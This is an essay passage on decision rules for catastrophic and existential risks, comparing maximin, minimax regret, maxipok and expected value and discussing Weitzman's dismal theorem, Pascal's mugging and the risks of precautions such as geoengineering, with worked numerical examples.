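Minimax regret also needs no probabilities, but it gives the opposite answer in that last case. The regret of an option is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. The planner chooses the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. If a ban is impossible, the greatest regret from skipping the safeguards is about $8,000 trillion, because they might have prevented the disaster. The greatest regret from paying for them is $100 billion, if the money is wasted.

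If a ban is possible, minimax regret selects it, as maximin does, because forgoing the project could cost $500 billion while going ahead in any form could cost thousands of trillions. The two rules give different answers more often when the losses are closer in size. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it, make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or fail to save it. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the chemical's harm to animals as −5. Adding the chemical could produce both losses, for a total of −17, so maximin favours doing nothing. But doing nothing could mean losing a lake that the chemical would have saved, a regret of 7, while adding it needlessly brings a regret of only 5. Minimax regret therefore favours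 adding it.

Chisholm and Clarke (1993) prefer minimax regret as a rule of precaution because it gives some weight to the benefits people give up. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Minimax regret also requires more information, since planners must know how much worse one outcome is than another, while maximin only requires them to rank the outcomes. Because planners measure regret against the best available option, adding a third option can reverse the ranking of the first two.

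### The worst probability in a range

A compromise is to keep probabilities but assume, for each option, the least favourable ones that the evidence allows. The planner calculates each option's expected value under those probabilities and chooses the option with the highest. Economists call this maxmin expected utility.

In the invented project, suppose the range runs from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000. The project's lowest value is −$300 billion without safeguards and $320 billion with them, so the planner requires safeguards. If the range extends to 1 in 1,000, the lowest value with safeguards is −$400 billion, and the planner bans the project. The rule suits hazards for which scientists can defend only an upper bound, since that bound can serve as the top of the range. It also makes research valuable, because a study that lowers the top of the range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would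 lead the planner to allow the guarded project, which is worth $320 billion even at the new worst case.

The weakness is that a single pessimistic estimate can determine the decision. Here anyone who persuades the government to include a value just above 5 in 10,000 can get a ban, even if all other estimates are a thousand times lower. The planner needs a standard for including estimates in the range, such as requiring their proponents to describe a mechanism and give an argument that others can check.

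A planner can soften the rule by applying minimax regret to the same range. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, safeguards are $400 billion worse than a ban, but if *p* is one in a million, a ban gives up $492 billion. Because the ban has the larger maximum regret, the planner requires safeguards instead. The planner would choose the ban only if the top of the range exceeded about 1.1 in 1,000. Neither rule is plainly more rational. Planners have reason to use minimax regret if they want to avoid giving up a good gamble as well as taking a bad one, and to keep the original rule if they care most about avoiding a bad one.

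### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) accepts that maximin is a poor general rule and asks when it would be reasonable. He imagines a choice between two options. The first leads to either winning $100 or getting shot, and the second to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Most people who had no idea of the probabilities would take the second, since the extra $50 is not worth any real chance of being shot.

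His principle builds on conditions that John Rawls set out in his theory of justice. Under what Gardiner calls the Rawlsian core precautionary principle, a planner should follow maximin when four conditions hold:

1. The planner has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The planner cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rules out have unacceptable outcomes.
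4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The last condition excludes invented disasters, but as Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has made a judgement about its probability. Applying the principle therefore requires at least a rough estimate of the probabilities it was supposed to do without.

Sunstein's main criticism is that the condition about gains makes the principle trivial. If removing an uncertain danger of catastrophe costs a dollar, people should pay it. Disputes arise because the cautious option is expensive. Gardiner applies his principle to climate change, arguing that the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein answers that trying to eliminate the worst case at once would make energy much more expensive and probably increase poverty and unemployment. He therefore finds it implausible that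 people could care little about what they would lose.

The objection is persuasive against a complete halt to emissions, but less so against gradual cuts. It also allows for cases where people agree that the gains are small but disagree about whether to act, because the danger is remote or the money comes from a particular industry. A principle that settled such cases would be modest but useful. Jonathan Aldred (2013) tries to make the condition easier to meet by reading it to mean that no gain could outweigh certain terrible losses. This reading depends on whether those losses can be measured on the same scale as ordinary benefits.

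Gardiner's principle is also harder to apply than it looks when no option is safe. In the invented project, people may well be glad to give up $100 billion for safeguards, but the project can still end in extinction with the safeguards in place. Only a ban guarantees a minimum outcome, and it forgoes the full $500 billion. The principle therefore gives clearer support to measures that remove a danger than to measures that only make it less likely, which make up most protection against existential risks.

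### Sunstein's conditions for maximin

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but lists four conditions under which it becomes attractive:

1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable, so cost-benefit analysis may support eliminating them.
2. They are very improbable, but so bad that cost-benefit analysis may still support eliminating them.
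3. The probability distribution has fat tails, so that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones.
4. Uncertainty is Knightian, and nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

Under the first two conditions, maximin gives the same result as an expected-value calculation. The hypothetical project meets the first condition if *p* is 1 in 10 and the second if *p* is 1 in 1,000, and the expected-value calculation favours a ban in both cases. Fat tails change that calculation, but planners can still use it if they know enough to calculate. Maximin adds something to expected value only under Knightian uncertainty.

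Sunstein describes a catastrophic harm precautionary principle, under which governments take elaborate steps against potentially horrific risks even when they have no probabilities. He would limit it with a rough comparison of costs and benefits that uses only the size of the outcomes. Planners should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by eliminating that worst case. Suppose a new technology could bring either net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, with unknown probabilities. Maximin favours a ban, but Sunstein would allow the technology because a country can easily absorb a $10 million loss. He would find a ban much easier to defend if the possible loss were a large part of the population.

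He also wants regulators to consider the best case. One technology may have an unknown chance of curing most diseases, just as another may have an unknown chance of causing a plague, and a rule that considers only the worst outcome gives the cure no weight. He observes that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. When catastrophe and miracle are both possible and neither can be assigned a probability, he thinks decision theory cannot settle the choice and someone has to use judgement.

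He considers strong protective measures reasonable, even if they turn out to be excessive, when the danger is a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He finds indirect support in experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in which people chose a principle for distributing income. Most preferred the highest average income subject to a guaranteed minimum over either the highest average alone or the best possible position for the poorest. A planner could similarly set a ceiling on the chance of extinction and weigh costs against benefits below it. This requires at least an upper bound on the probability, so it cannot be used under complete uncertainty.

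### Maxipok

Bostrom proposes a rule specifically for existential risk called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Unlike maximin, maxipok can rank the options even when none is safe, because the planner compares how likely catastrophe is under each one. Safeguards that cut the probability tenfold are therefore better than none.

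Under maxipok, reducing other dangers also counts in a project's favour. If the invented project adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction but pays for defences that lower the chance of a fatal pandemic by 1 in 100,000, a planner who follows maxipok approves it, while one who considers only the project's worst outcome does not. But if the project brings only money, the planner who follows maxipok bans it at every *p* above zero. Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb because people have other moral aims, and he recommends it to those who want to benefit humanity as a whole.

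Bostrom argues that if a billion people can live on Earth at any time for another billion years, there could be 10^16 future lives of normal length. Lowering the chance of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would then be worth 10^8 lives in expectation. Counting those lives in the invented project, still at $1 million each, lowers the threshold for a ban from 5 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10 billion. The expected-value calculation and maxipok then give the same answer for almost any risk worth discussing. Bostrom had earlier written that for people who maximise total wellbeing and are neutral towards risk, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", as quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*.

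Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts Bostrom's view that future lives count fully but disputes the calculation, which applies a risk reduction of 10^−8 to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century has to be below about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20 per cent for this century. A reduction that sounds tiny therefore requires cutting the risk per century about a hundred-thousandfold and keeping it that low for ten million centuries, and people alive today have little control over almost all of those centuries.

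Thorstad also objects that calculations for one hazard usually ignore the others. People saved from a pandemic this century may still die out in a nuclear war in the next. Suppose that humanity would have 10^12 years of human life in each century it survives, that the total risk per century is *r*, and that biological catastrophe contributes *b* to it. A programme that permanently lowers the biological risk by 1 per cent then adds roughly

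*10^12 × 0.01b / r²*

years of life. Because *r* is squared, a dangerous world makes it much less valuable to remove any single danger. This is awkward for writers who stress how high the total risk is in order to argue for reducing it.

Thorstad tests the point on Millett and Snyder-Beattie's (2017) study of a $250 billion biosecurity programme. In one of their models, the programme costs $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. With a total risk of 20 per cent per century, Thorstad gets $7,100 to $20,000 if the programme lowers the risk permanently, and $35,000 to $100,000 if it lowers the risk only in the current century. He estimates that the best health charities save a year of life for about $100. With a total risk of 1 per cent per century and a permanent reduction, the cost barely changes from the original estimate.

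These results assume that the risk stays constant. If it is high now but will soon become very low, surviving this century secures a long future, and Bostrom's argument regains much of its strength. Nobody has good evidence that this will happen. Shulman and Thornley's calculation depends less on future risk because most of the lives it counts are those of people already alive, so a package can be worth funding whatever happens to later generations. Thorstad's criticism weakens the claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly more valuable than anything else, but it does not show that governments spend enough on it.

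In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object to maxipok's division of futures into OK and not OK. They imagine a world government that could lower the chance of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but whose authoritarian rule would permanently make the future 5 per cent less good. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. A planner who follows maxipok still chooses the government, because a 5 per cent loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

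MacAskill and Assadi argue that maxipok is safe only if almost all futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. Futures might divide this way because any civilisation able to survive might eventually discover and pursue what is best. They might also do so because some uses of resources might be so much better than all others that a civilisation either finds them or achieves comparatively little. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, and that rival groups could divide up space and use their shares very differently, so the value of the future could lie almost anywhere in between. They also think that values and institutions may become fixed this century, so smaller improvements could last as long as civilisation does.

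A defender can reply that maxipok is only a rule of thumb and that its users should make an exception for such a government, but this is the kind of government that worried planners are most likely to propose. A planner following maxipok would accept a permanent loss of 5 per cent of the future's value for a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of extinction, or even for a cut of a thousandth of a point. The rule is therefore safer for choosing among research programmes than for designing institutions that might become permanent. A reader of the essay made the more practical objection that people often do not know which option lowers the risk. Slowing AI development might lower it, but so might developing safe AI before someone careless builds a dangerous system.

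### Matching the rule to the hazard

The table applies the rules to the invented project, counting only disasters that the project causes.

| Rule | *p* from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | *p* from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | *p* up to 1 in 1,000, no ban possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Unguarded or safeguards, depending on *p* | Any of the three, depending on *p* | Unguarded or safeguards, depending on *p* |
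| Maximin | Ban | Ban | Unguarded |
| Minimax regret, by outcome | Ban | Ban | Safeguards |
| Worst probability in the range | Safeguards | Ban | Safeguards |
| Minimax regret over the range | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Core precautionary principle | Ban if $500 billion matters little | Ban if $500 billion matters little | No guidance |
| Maxipok | Ban | Ban | Safeguards |

Existential risks all have unacceptable outcomes, but they differ on Gardiner's other conditions. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit, so asteroids don't meet his condition that reliable probabilities are unavailable. Expected value works well enough for deciding how many telescopes to buy. A particle collider has no reliable probability of causing disaster, only an upper bound, and physicists doubt that the disaster is realistic. It is natural to judge the collider by the highest probability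 in the range, provided that the range allows for mistakes in the safety argument.

Mirror bacteria come closest to meeting all four conditions. The threat is credible and possibly irreversible, but no one can give it a defensible probability. A ban on creating the bacteria would remove the danger at its source and probably sacrifice few benefits, since researchers could still work with nonliving mirror molecules.

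For nuclear war, the answer depends on the measure proposed. Abolition fails the condition about gains because states that rely on nuclear deterrence care a great deal about what they would lose by giving up their weapons. Taking missiles off hair-trigger alert might meet the condition if the loss of deterrence is small, but it would make war less likely, not impossible. Planners therefore have to compare probabilities, even rough ones. Published estimates of the yearly chance of war between the United States and Russia include 0.38 per cent, and 0.02 to 0.5 per cent for a war arising from a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis.

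Advanced AI clearly fails the condition about gains, since even many people who fear it expect it to bring great benefits. An expected-value calculation is possible but uncomfortable. If each life is valued at $1 million, the forecasting tournament's median risk estimates of 0.38 per cent from superforecasters and 3 per cent from AI experts imply an expected loss for eight billion people of between about $30 trillion and $240 trillion, before discounting and without counting later generations. Someone who wants to go ahead without further safeguards has to argue that the benefits exceed this loss, that the estimates are far too high, or that safeguards would not lower the risk enough to justify their cost. Safeguards that cut the risk by even a tenth would be worth about $3 trillion on the lower estimate, so this calculation supports large spending on safety much more readily than it supports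 a ban.

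## Handling tiny probabilities and the dangers of the precaution itself

Multiplying each loss by its probability normally keeps unlikely dangers from dominating a decision. This fails when the possible losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink, because a few very unlikely outcomes can then outweigh everything else. Planners who look only at worst cases encounter this problem sooner, and they can also overlook the chance that a drastic precaution will itself cause a catastrophe.

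### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Suppose a hazard has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a loss of 1, a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of 10, a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of 100, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 0.01 to the expected loss, so the expected loss is infinite. If each probability were a hundredth of the one before, instead of a tenth, the expected loss would be just over 0.011.

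In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) argued that climate change may resemble the unlimited case. His "dismal theorem" starts from ignorance about extremes. If analysts know the average and spread of a normal distribution, they can calculate that an outcome ten standard deviations worse than average has a chance below 1 in 10^23. If they have to estimate both from ten observations, the chance rises to about 3 in a million, because the true spread may be larger than their estimate. The distribution then has a fat tail. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as a normal distribution's.

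Weitzman also assumes that a loss hurts people more if they are already poor. In his numerical examples, each halving of consumption hurts twice as much as the one before, so the harm has no limit as consumption approaches zero. The chance of *n* halvings shrinks like a power of *n*, such as 1/*n*^10, while the harm grows like 2^*n*. Because 2^*n* eventually exceeds any power of *n*, the expected loss is infinite. Strictly, the theorem concerns how much people would give up today for one more certain unit of consumption in the future, which grows without limit for the same reason.

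To show that this might matter in practice, Weitzman averaged 22 studies of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet and got roughly a 5 per cent chance of more than 7°C. After allowing for gases that warming could release from thawing soils, he assumed a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C within about two centuries and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers extremely crude. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that a doubling would very likely bring between 2 and 5°C. That makes his figures look high, although the panel's range leaves out some slow feedbacks.

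Weitzman did not think anyone should pay an infinite sum. He stopped the calculation by setting a floor under consumption, which he tied to the value people place on survival. Let *λ* be that value as a multiple of a person's yearly consumption, and *q* the chance of a catastrophe that ends life. His formulas imply that people would give up a share of their consumption equal to

*qλ / (1 + qλ)*

to remove the danger.

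| Chance of catastrophe | *λ* = 100 | *λ* = 1,000 | *λ* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Studies of how people value their own lives suggest a *λ* of about 100. Weitzman thought the figure for a whole civilisation should be much higher but could not say how much. No observation can settle the question, so how much a planner should spend depends heavily on where they cap the loss.

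### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, develops this reply, arguing that a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite only if it is very fat relative to people's aversion to risk. Nordhaus examined ten-year falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe slumps were common, but their frequency dropped fairly quickly as they became more extreme. With a tail of that shape, the theorem requires a risk-aversion coefficient of at least 4, while Weitzman's examples use 2. Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the world by more than about 12°C.

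The slump data are weak evidence about global catastrophe because a country in collapse can import food and receive aid, and records of surviving countries cannot include an extinction. The temperature limit does not help much either, since 12°C of warming could be ruinous.

Nordhaus is more persuasive about what infinite losses would commit people to. Suppose deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Without Weitzman's floor, society would have to pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus observes that real societies accept a tiny chance of ruin when removing it would be prohibitively expensive. He also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If nobody could stop the largest asteroids, those asteroids should not affect spending on deflection, however much they add to the expected loss.

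In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) accepts that economists can easily remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or limiting the harm, but he objects that the finite answer then depends on obscure details of how they did it. He wants them to publish results under many different assumptions about extreme outcomes and to tell politicians when the results disagree. His objection holds despite Nordhaus's criticisms, because the figures in the table are all finite and still range from 0.01 to 98 per cent.

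### Pascal's mugging and the many gods

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God because an infinite reward, however unlikely, outweighs any earthly loss. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same reasoning in Weitzman's theorem.

Large finite stakes can cause similar trouble. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky devised and Bostrom retold, an unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the stranger will keep the promise. The expected gain is 100 happy days, which is worth more to him than the wallet, so he hands it over. If he had been more doubtful, the stranger could have promised more. The same trick works with threats, so a planner who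 responds to every conceivable catastrophe can be exploited by anyone who describes a larger one.

Pascal's argument is also weak because he considered only the Christian God, when a jealous rival god might punish Christians for ever. If both punishments are infinitely bad, belief and disbelief both carry an infinite expected loss, and the wager gives no reason to choose either. Rendall applies this "many-gods objection" to climate policy. High emissions might ruin the planet, but in an example he takes from the philosopher Neil Manson, emissions cuts might conceivably cause a depression, bring militarist regimes to power and end in nuclear war. High emissions might also prompt voters to elect a green government, or benevolent aliens to intervene. If we treat every chance of an infinite outcome as infinitely important, every policy is both infinitely good and infinitely bad.

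Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, argue that the objection is a formal problem for the wager, not a substantive one. Rendall has a simpler answer for catastrophes, which is that losing humanity would be enormously but not infinitely bad, so probabilities still matter. For example, both raising and cutting emissions could lead to permanent poverty, but raising them is much more likely to.

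It can still be rational to act on a theory that is probably false. Suppose a homeowner is 60 per cent confident in an adviser who puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000, and 40 per cent confident in one who puts it at 1 in 1,000. Insurance costs $200 a year and would pay $500,000 after a fire. The expected yearly payout is $50 on the more credible adviser's figure, but $230 when both figures are weighted by the homeowner's confidence in them, so the homeowner should buy the policy. Rendall adapts this example from Weitzman, and both think it supports insuring against extreme climate change.

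### Munthe's black hole challenge

Even a finite loss may seem large enough to justify unlimited spending. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, asks when people may stop investigating an existential risk. Drug regulators never have complete evidence, so they approve drugs that meet a set standard. The standard is partly arbitrary, but at some point getting the drug to patients matters more than running another trial. With an existential risk, nothing seems to matter more than being sure. Each such risk therefore seems to justify using all of society's resources, and the first one identified could leave nothing for the others.

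Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about existential risk, had answered an earlier version of this challenge by arguing that there is better evidence for existential risks than for religious doctrines, and that he and others were asking for only a moderate amount of research. Munthe replies that, with so much at stake, Häggström then needs a reason for stopping at a moderate amount.

One possible reason is that a certain level of investigation is good enough. Munthe imagines ten options for a new farm technology, from using it immediately to never using it, with increasing amounts of research in between. If one of the middle options is good enough, doing less would be irresponsible, and doing more would be much harder to justify. The standard for "good enough" would have to be absolute, because if it were a compromise among the options, the possibility of extinction would shift it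 towards spending everything. Munthe admits he has not worked out such a standard.

Munthe slightly prefers a practical answer. People are reluctant both to start open-ended projects and to abandon projects they have started, so planners should fix the end points and exit points in advance. For example, a government could fund research on mirror bacteria for five years and extend it only if immune cells failed to respond to mirror molecules. The exact limits would be somewhat arbitrary, but Munthe thinks this matters less when their purpose is to get people to take sensible precautions at all.

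The challenge is less severe if the loss is finite and planners compare costs with benefits. Because protective measures overlap, as Shulman and Thornley argue, planners can stop when the next billion dollars would do more good if spent on another danger or on a hospital. But if planners give full weight to all future generations, they may spend a very large share of society's resources before reaching that point, so they would still need something like Munthe's limits.

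### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to ignore any probability below a threshold, such as one in a million. This deals with the mugger, but Munthe and Weitzman both object that any threshold is arbitrary. A threshold is also easy to evade. If a laboratory plans 1,000 experiments, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of disaster, every experiment falls below the threshold, although the total risk is about 1 in 2,000. The threshold therefore has to apply to whole programmes, and somebody has to decide what counts as one programme.

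Nordhaus describes a way to check whether the choice of probability threshold matters. Officials who decide how close to a fault line people may build might consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. They can then repeat the analysis with thresholds of 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on. If the safe distance stays near 100 metres, they can ignore even rarer earthquakes. If it grows to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the policy depends on the threshold they choose.

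Another remedy is to put a ceiling on how good or bad any outcome can be. The mugger then gains nothing by promising more, and expected losses stay finite. But making an enormous disaster even worse then hardly counts. If the ceiling is close to the badness of eight billion deaths, the loss of all later generations adds almost nothing. The planner also has to choose the ceiling, which raises the same problem as choosing *λ*.

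Rendall's main remedy is to require a known mechanism for the harm. Scientists have good theoretical and empirical reasons to think that more greenhouse gas is more dangerous than less, and nuclear war meets the same standard. For most other imaginable disasters, people have no more reason to fear acting than to fear not acting. Weitzman uses a similar argument about genetically modified crops and reaches the opposite conclusion from Taleb and colleagues. He argues that evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes, so a crop designed for human use is unlikely to outcompete wild plants.

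Requiring a mechanism would rule out precautions against hazards that scientists do not yet understand. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930, but chemists did not describe how they could damage the ozone layer until 1974. Rendall would not dismiss even strange possibilities out of hand. One of his examples, adapted from Jon Elster, is that television broadcasts might attract hostile aliens.

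Planners can also discount speculative estimates. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that the option that looks best usually does so partly because of mistakes, and that more speculative options leave more room for error. It also objects to people who dismiss all work on existential risk by ridiculing arguments that rely on a 1 in 10^21 chance of helping. The forecasting tournament's median estimates for AI are far larger than that.

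*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, shows that no general theory avoids all these difficulties. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 per cent, which seems a good trade. He keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by a thousandth. After 50,000 exchanges the reward is inconceivably long, but the chance of getting it is only about 2 in 10^22.

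Someone who accepts every exchange trades a certain year of life for almost certain death, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Someone who refuses an exchange gives up an enormous gain to avoid a slight fall in probability, which they call timidity. Someone could also approve of each exchange but still prefer the first ticket to the last, which means denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

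People who maximise expected value without a ceiling are reckless, while those who adopt thresholds or ceilings are timid. Timidity seems the least bad choice for probabilities around 10^−22, because nobody can say with any confidence which action is better on the basis of such remote chances. But it does not justify ignoring a danger with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

### When the precaution has a worst case of its own

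In November 2001 US officials were worried that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Vice-President Dick Cheney said that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of this, the government had to respond as if it were certain. In terms of expected loss, however, acting on a 1 per cent chance makes sense only if the feared harm is at least a hundred times as bad as the harm the response would do.

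The US government justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly as protection against weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles, and the war and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians. A precaution can be reasonable even if the alarm turns out to be false, just as fire insurance can be reasonable even if the house never burns. But the invasion did far more harm than buying insurance does, and it could have caused the kind of attack its supporters feared. In October 2002, CIA director George Tenet told the Senate that Saddam Hussein would probably become much less constrained about terrorism if he concluded that an American attack was inevitable.

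Rendall imagines a senator deciding how to vote on the war. The senator sees a 40 per cent chance that Saddam has the weapons and is likely to use them, a 30 per cent chance that he has them but can be deterred, and a 30 per cent chance that he has none and can be kept from getting any. The most alarming possibility is also the most likely, but peace has a 60 per cent chance of being the better choice. The senator must still compare how bad each mistake would be. The same probabilities would favour war if it were certain to prevent an attack and an attack would be more than two and a half times as bad as the war. The case for war is weaker if it might provoke an attack.

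The worst case for solar geoengineering could be global. In the most discussed version, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The particles fall out within a year or two, so the flights would have to continue for as long as people wanted the cooling. If a war or pandemic stopped the flights after decades of rising emissions, most of the suppressed warming would return within a decade or two, while societies were already struggling.

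Doing without geoengineering has its own worst case, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. Weitzman estimates that about 35 per cent of any added carbon dioxide remains after 100 years and 20 per cent after 1,000. If people discovered too late that the climate was very sensitive, they could not reverse the warming quickly by cutting emissions. Weitzman asks how the tail risks of geoengineering and nuclear power compare with those of climate change, but does not claim to know. Geoengineering could be made less dangerous by using it to offset only a small part of the warming, so that a sudden stop would be survivable.

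Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes a rule that favours caution but also counts the drawbacks of precautions. Planners give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring good ones. In one version, they square the probability of the better outcome. If a policy has a 99 per cent chance of ending well, they count this as 98 per cent, so the 1 per cent chance of disaster counts almost double. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster also counts roughly double, but its weight stays tiny. Buchak concludes that people should accept high costs to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster. If planners also apply the rule to disasters that a precaution could cause, they cannot treat the precaution as safe.

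### Writing both worst cases

Manson's story about emissions cuts and nuclear war is conceivable, but warming could also cause a depression and bring militarists to power. A planner who accepts such a chain of events as an argument against cutting emissions must accept it as an argument against warming too. The following procedure helps to keep the comparison fair:

1. List the options, including doing nothing, waiting for better evidence and taking a smaller precaution.
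2. Describe the worst plausible outcome of each option, from its cause to the failure of recovery. Use the same period and the same standard of evidence for every step.
3. Have different people write the cases for acting and for not acting, and ask each to challenge the other's weakest step.
4. Cross out any disaster that is equally likely under every option.
5. Give each remaining case a range of probabilities, and see whether the ranking changes with the threshold or the ceiling on losses.
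6. Decide in advance what evidence, or what date, would end the precaution.

| Precaution | Worst case if people take it | Worst case if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Invading Iraq in 2003 | The invasion provokes an attack with hidden weapons, and the country collapses into years of war | Terrorists obtain a weapon and destroy a city |
| Solar geoengineering | The flights stop and decades of suppressed warming return quickly | Warming exceeds what societies can survive, and nobody can cool the planet in time |
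| A ban on creating mirror bacteria | People lose medicines that only mirror cells could have made | The bacteria spread through soil, crops and people, and nobody can remove them |

For Iraq, both outcomes are terrible but humanity would survive them, so officials could have compared them by ordinary expected loss. For geoengineering, both outcomes could be global, and the decision depends on how likely each one is and how much warming the particles would hide. For mirror bacteria, the comparison strongly favors a ban, because people can live without medicines they have never had. But that comparison covers only the ban itself, and if governments wanted to enforce it with worldwide surveillance, they would need to describe the worst case for the surveillance too.

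## Deciding which harms may be traded against each other

To trade harms against each other, a planner must judge which is worse, but some people who favour the security approach refuse to do this for extinction. Suppose a new technology would save 600,000 lives a year but add a one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the added risk equals eight expected deaths, so a statistical manager would approve the technology. Someone who rejects it may be claiming that money cannot compensate for extinction, that survival has lexical priority over all other goods, or that nobody can rank extinction against other harms at all. Each claim needs its own argument, and the last two contradict each other, because giving survival priority means ranking extinction against other harms.

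### What money cannot compensate

Nobody could collect compensation after extinction, and no sum would persuade people to accept certain extinction. The same is true of a single death. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) notes that the American value of a statistical life does not allow anyone to pay that amount and kill a person, and that most people ignore that figure when miners are trapped underground. Goodall suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

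A simple formula, based on the current American figure, shows what this would mean. Let the price of a risk *p* be

*$14.2 million × p / (1 − p)*

A 1 in 100,000 risk of death then costs $142, an even chance costs $14.2 million, and a 99 per cent chance costs $1.4 billion. No sum is enough for certain death, but small risks still have an ordinary price. A planner could price extinction in the same way, with a much larger multiplier. The fact that money cannot compensate for extinction therefore does not rule out accepting a small risk of it. It also does not settle the case of the new technology, whose benefit is saved lives rather than money.

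In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz gives a deeper reason for refusing to name a price. Many people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to leave their spouse for a month, although they might accept a job that kept them away for as long. Raz argues that refusing to exchange companionship for money is part of what it is to have such a relationship. Similarly, one might think that a government willing to quote a price for humanity has not understood what it is protecting. The philosopher Ruth Chang replies that people who refuse to sell a friendship normally do compare it with the money, and emphatically judge the friendship to be worth more.

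### Whether anyone can rank the harms

Two harms are incommensurable if they cannot be measured on a common scale. People can still rank such harms, as when they judge losing a leg to be worse than missing a train. Chang therefore distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability, where no ranking holds. Raz uses "incommensurable" to mean incomparable, which has caused some confusion.

The usual argument for the stronger idea is the small-improvement test. Suppose someone has to choose between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and judges neither to be better. If the careers were exactly equal in value, raising the lawyer's salary by £100 a year would make law the better choice. Most people would still be undecided, so on this argument neither career is better and they are not equally good.

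The test works best on extinction when the alternative is also terrible. Someone might be unable to say whether extinction is worse than a cruel dictatorship that lasts as long as humanity does. Giving everyone one extra free day a year would make life under the dictatorship slightly better. If the two outcomes had been equally bad before, the improved dictatorship would be better than extinction, yet the person may still be unable to choose. John Broome, a philosopher and economist, offers a different explanation for this, that "better than" is vague in the way that "bald" is. People may also hesitate because they do not know enough about the outcomes, and the test cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

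It also does not show that extinction is incomparable with everything, since extinction is plainly worse than a broken finger. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang uses clear cases like this to defend a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Mozart was plainly more creative than a very bad painter. Imagine a series of painters that starts with the bad one and ends with Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the one before. Chang argues that no small step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, although neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. She calls them "on a par". Critics answer that small steps can add up to a change of kind, as when someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain.

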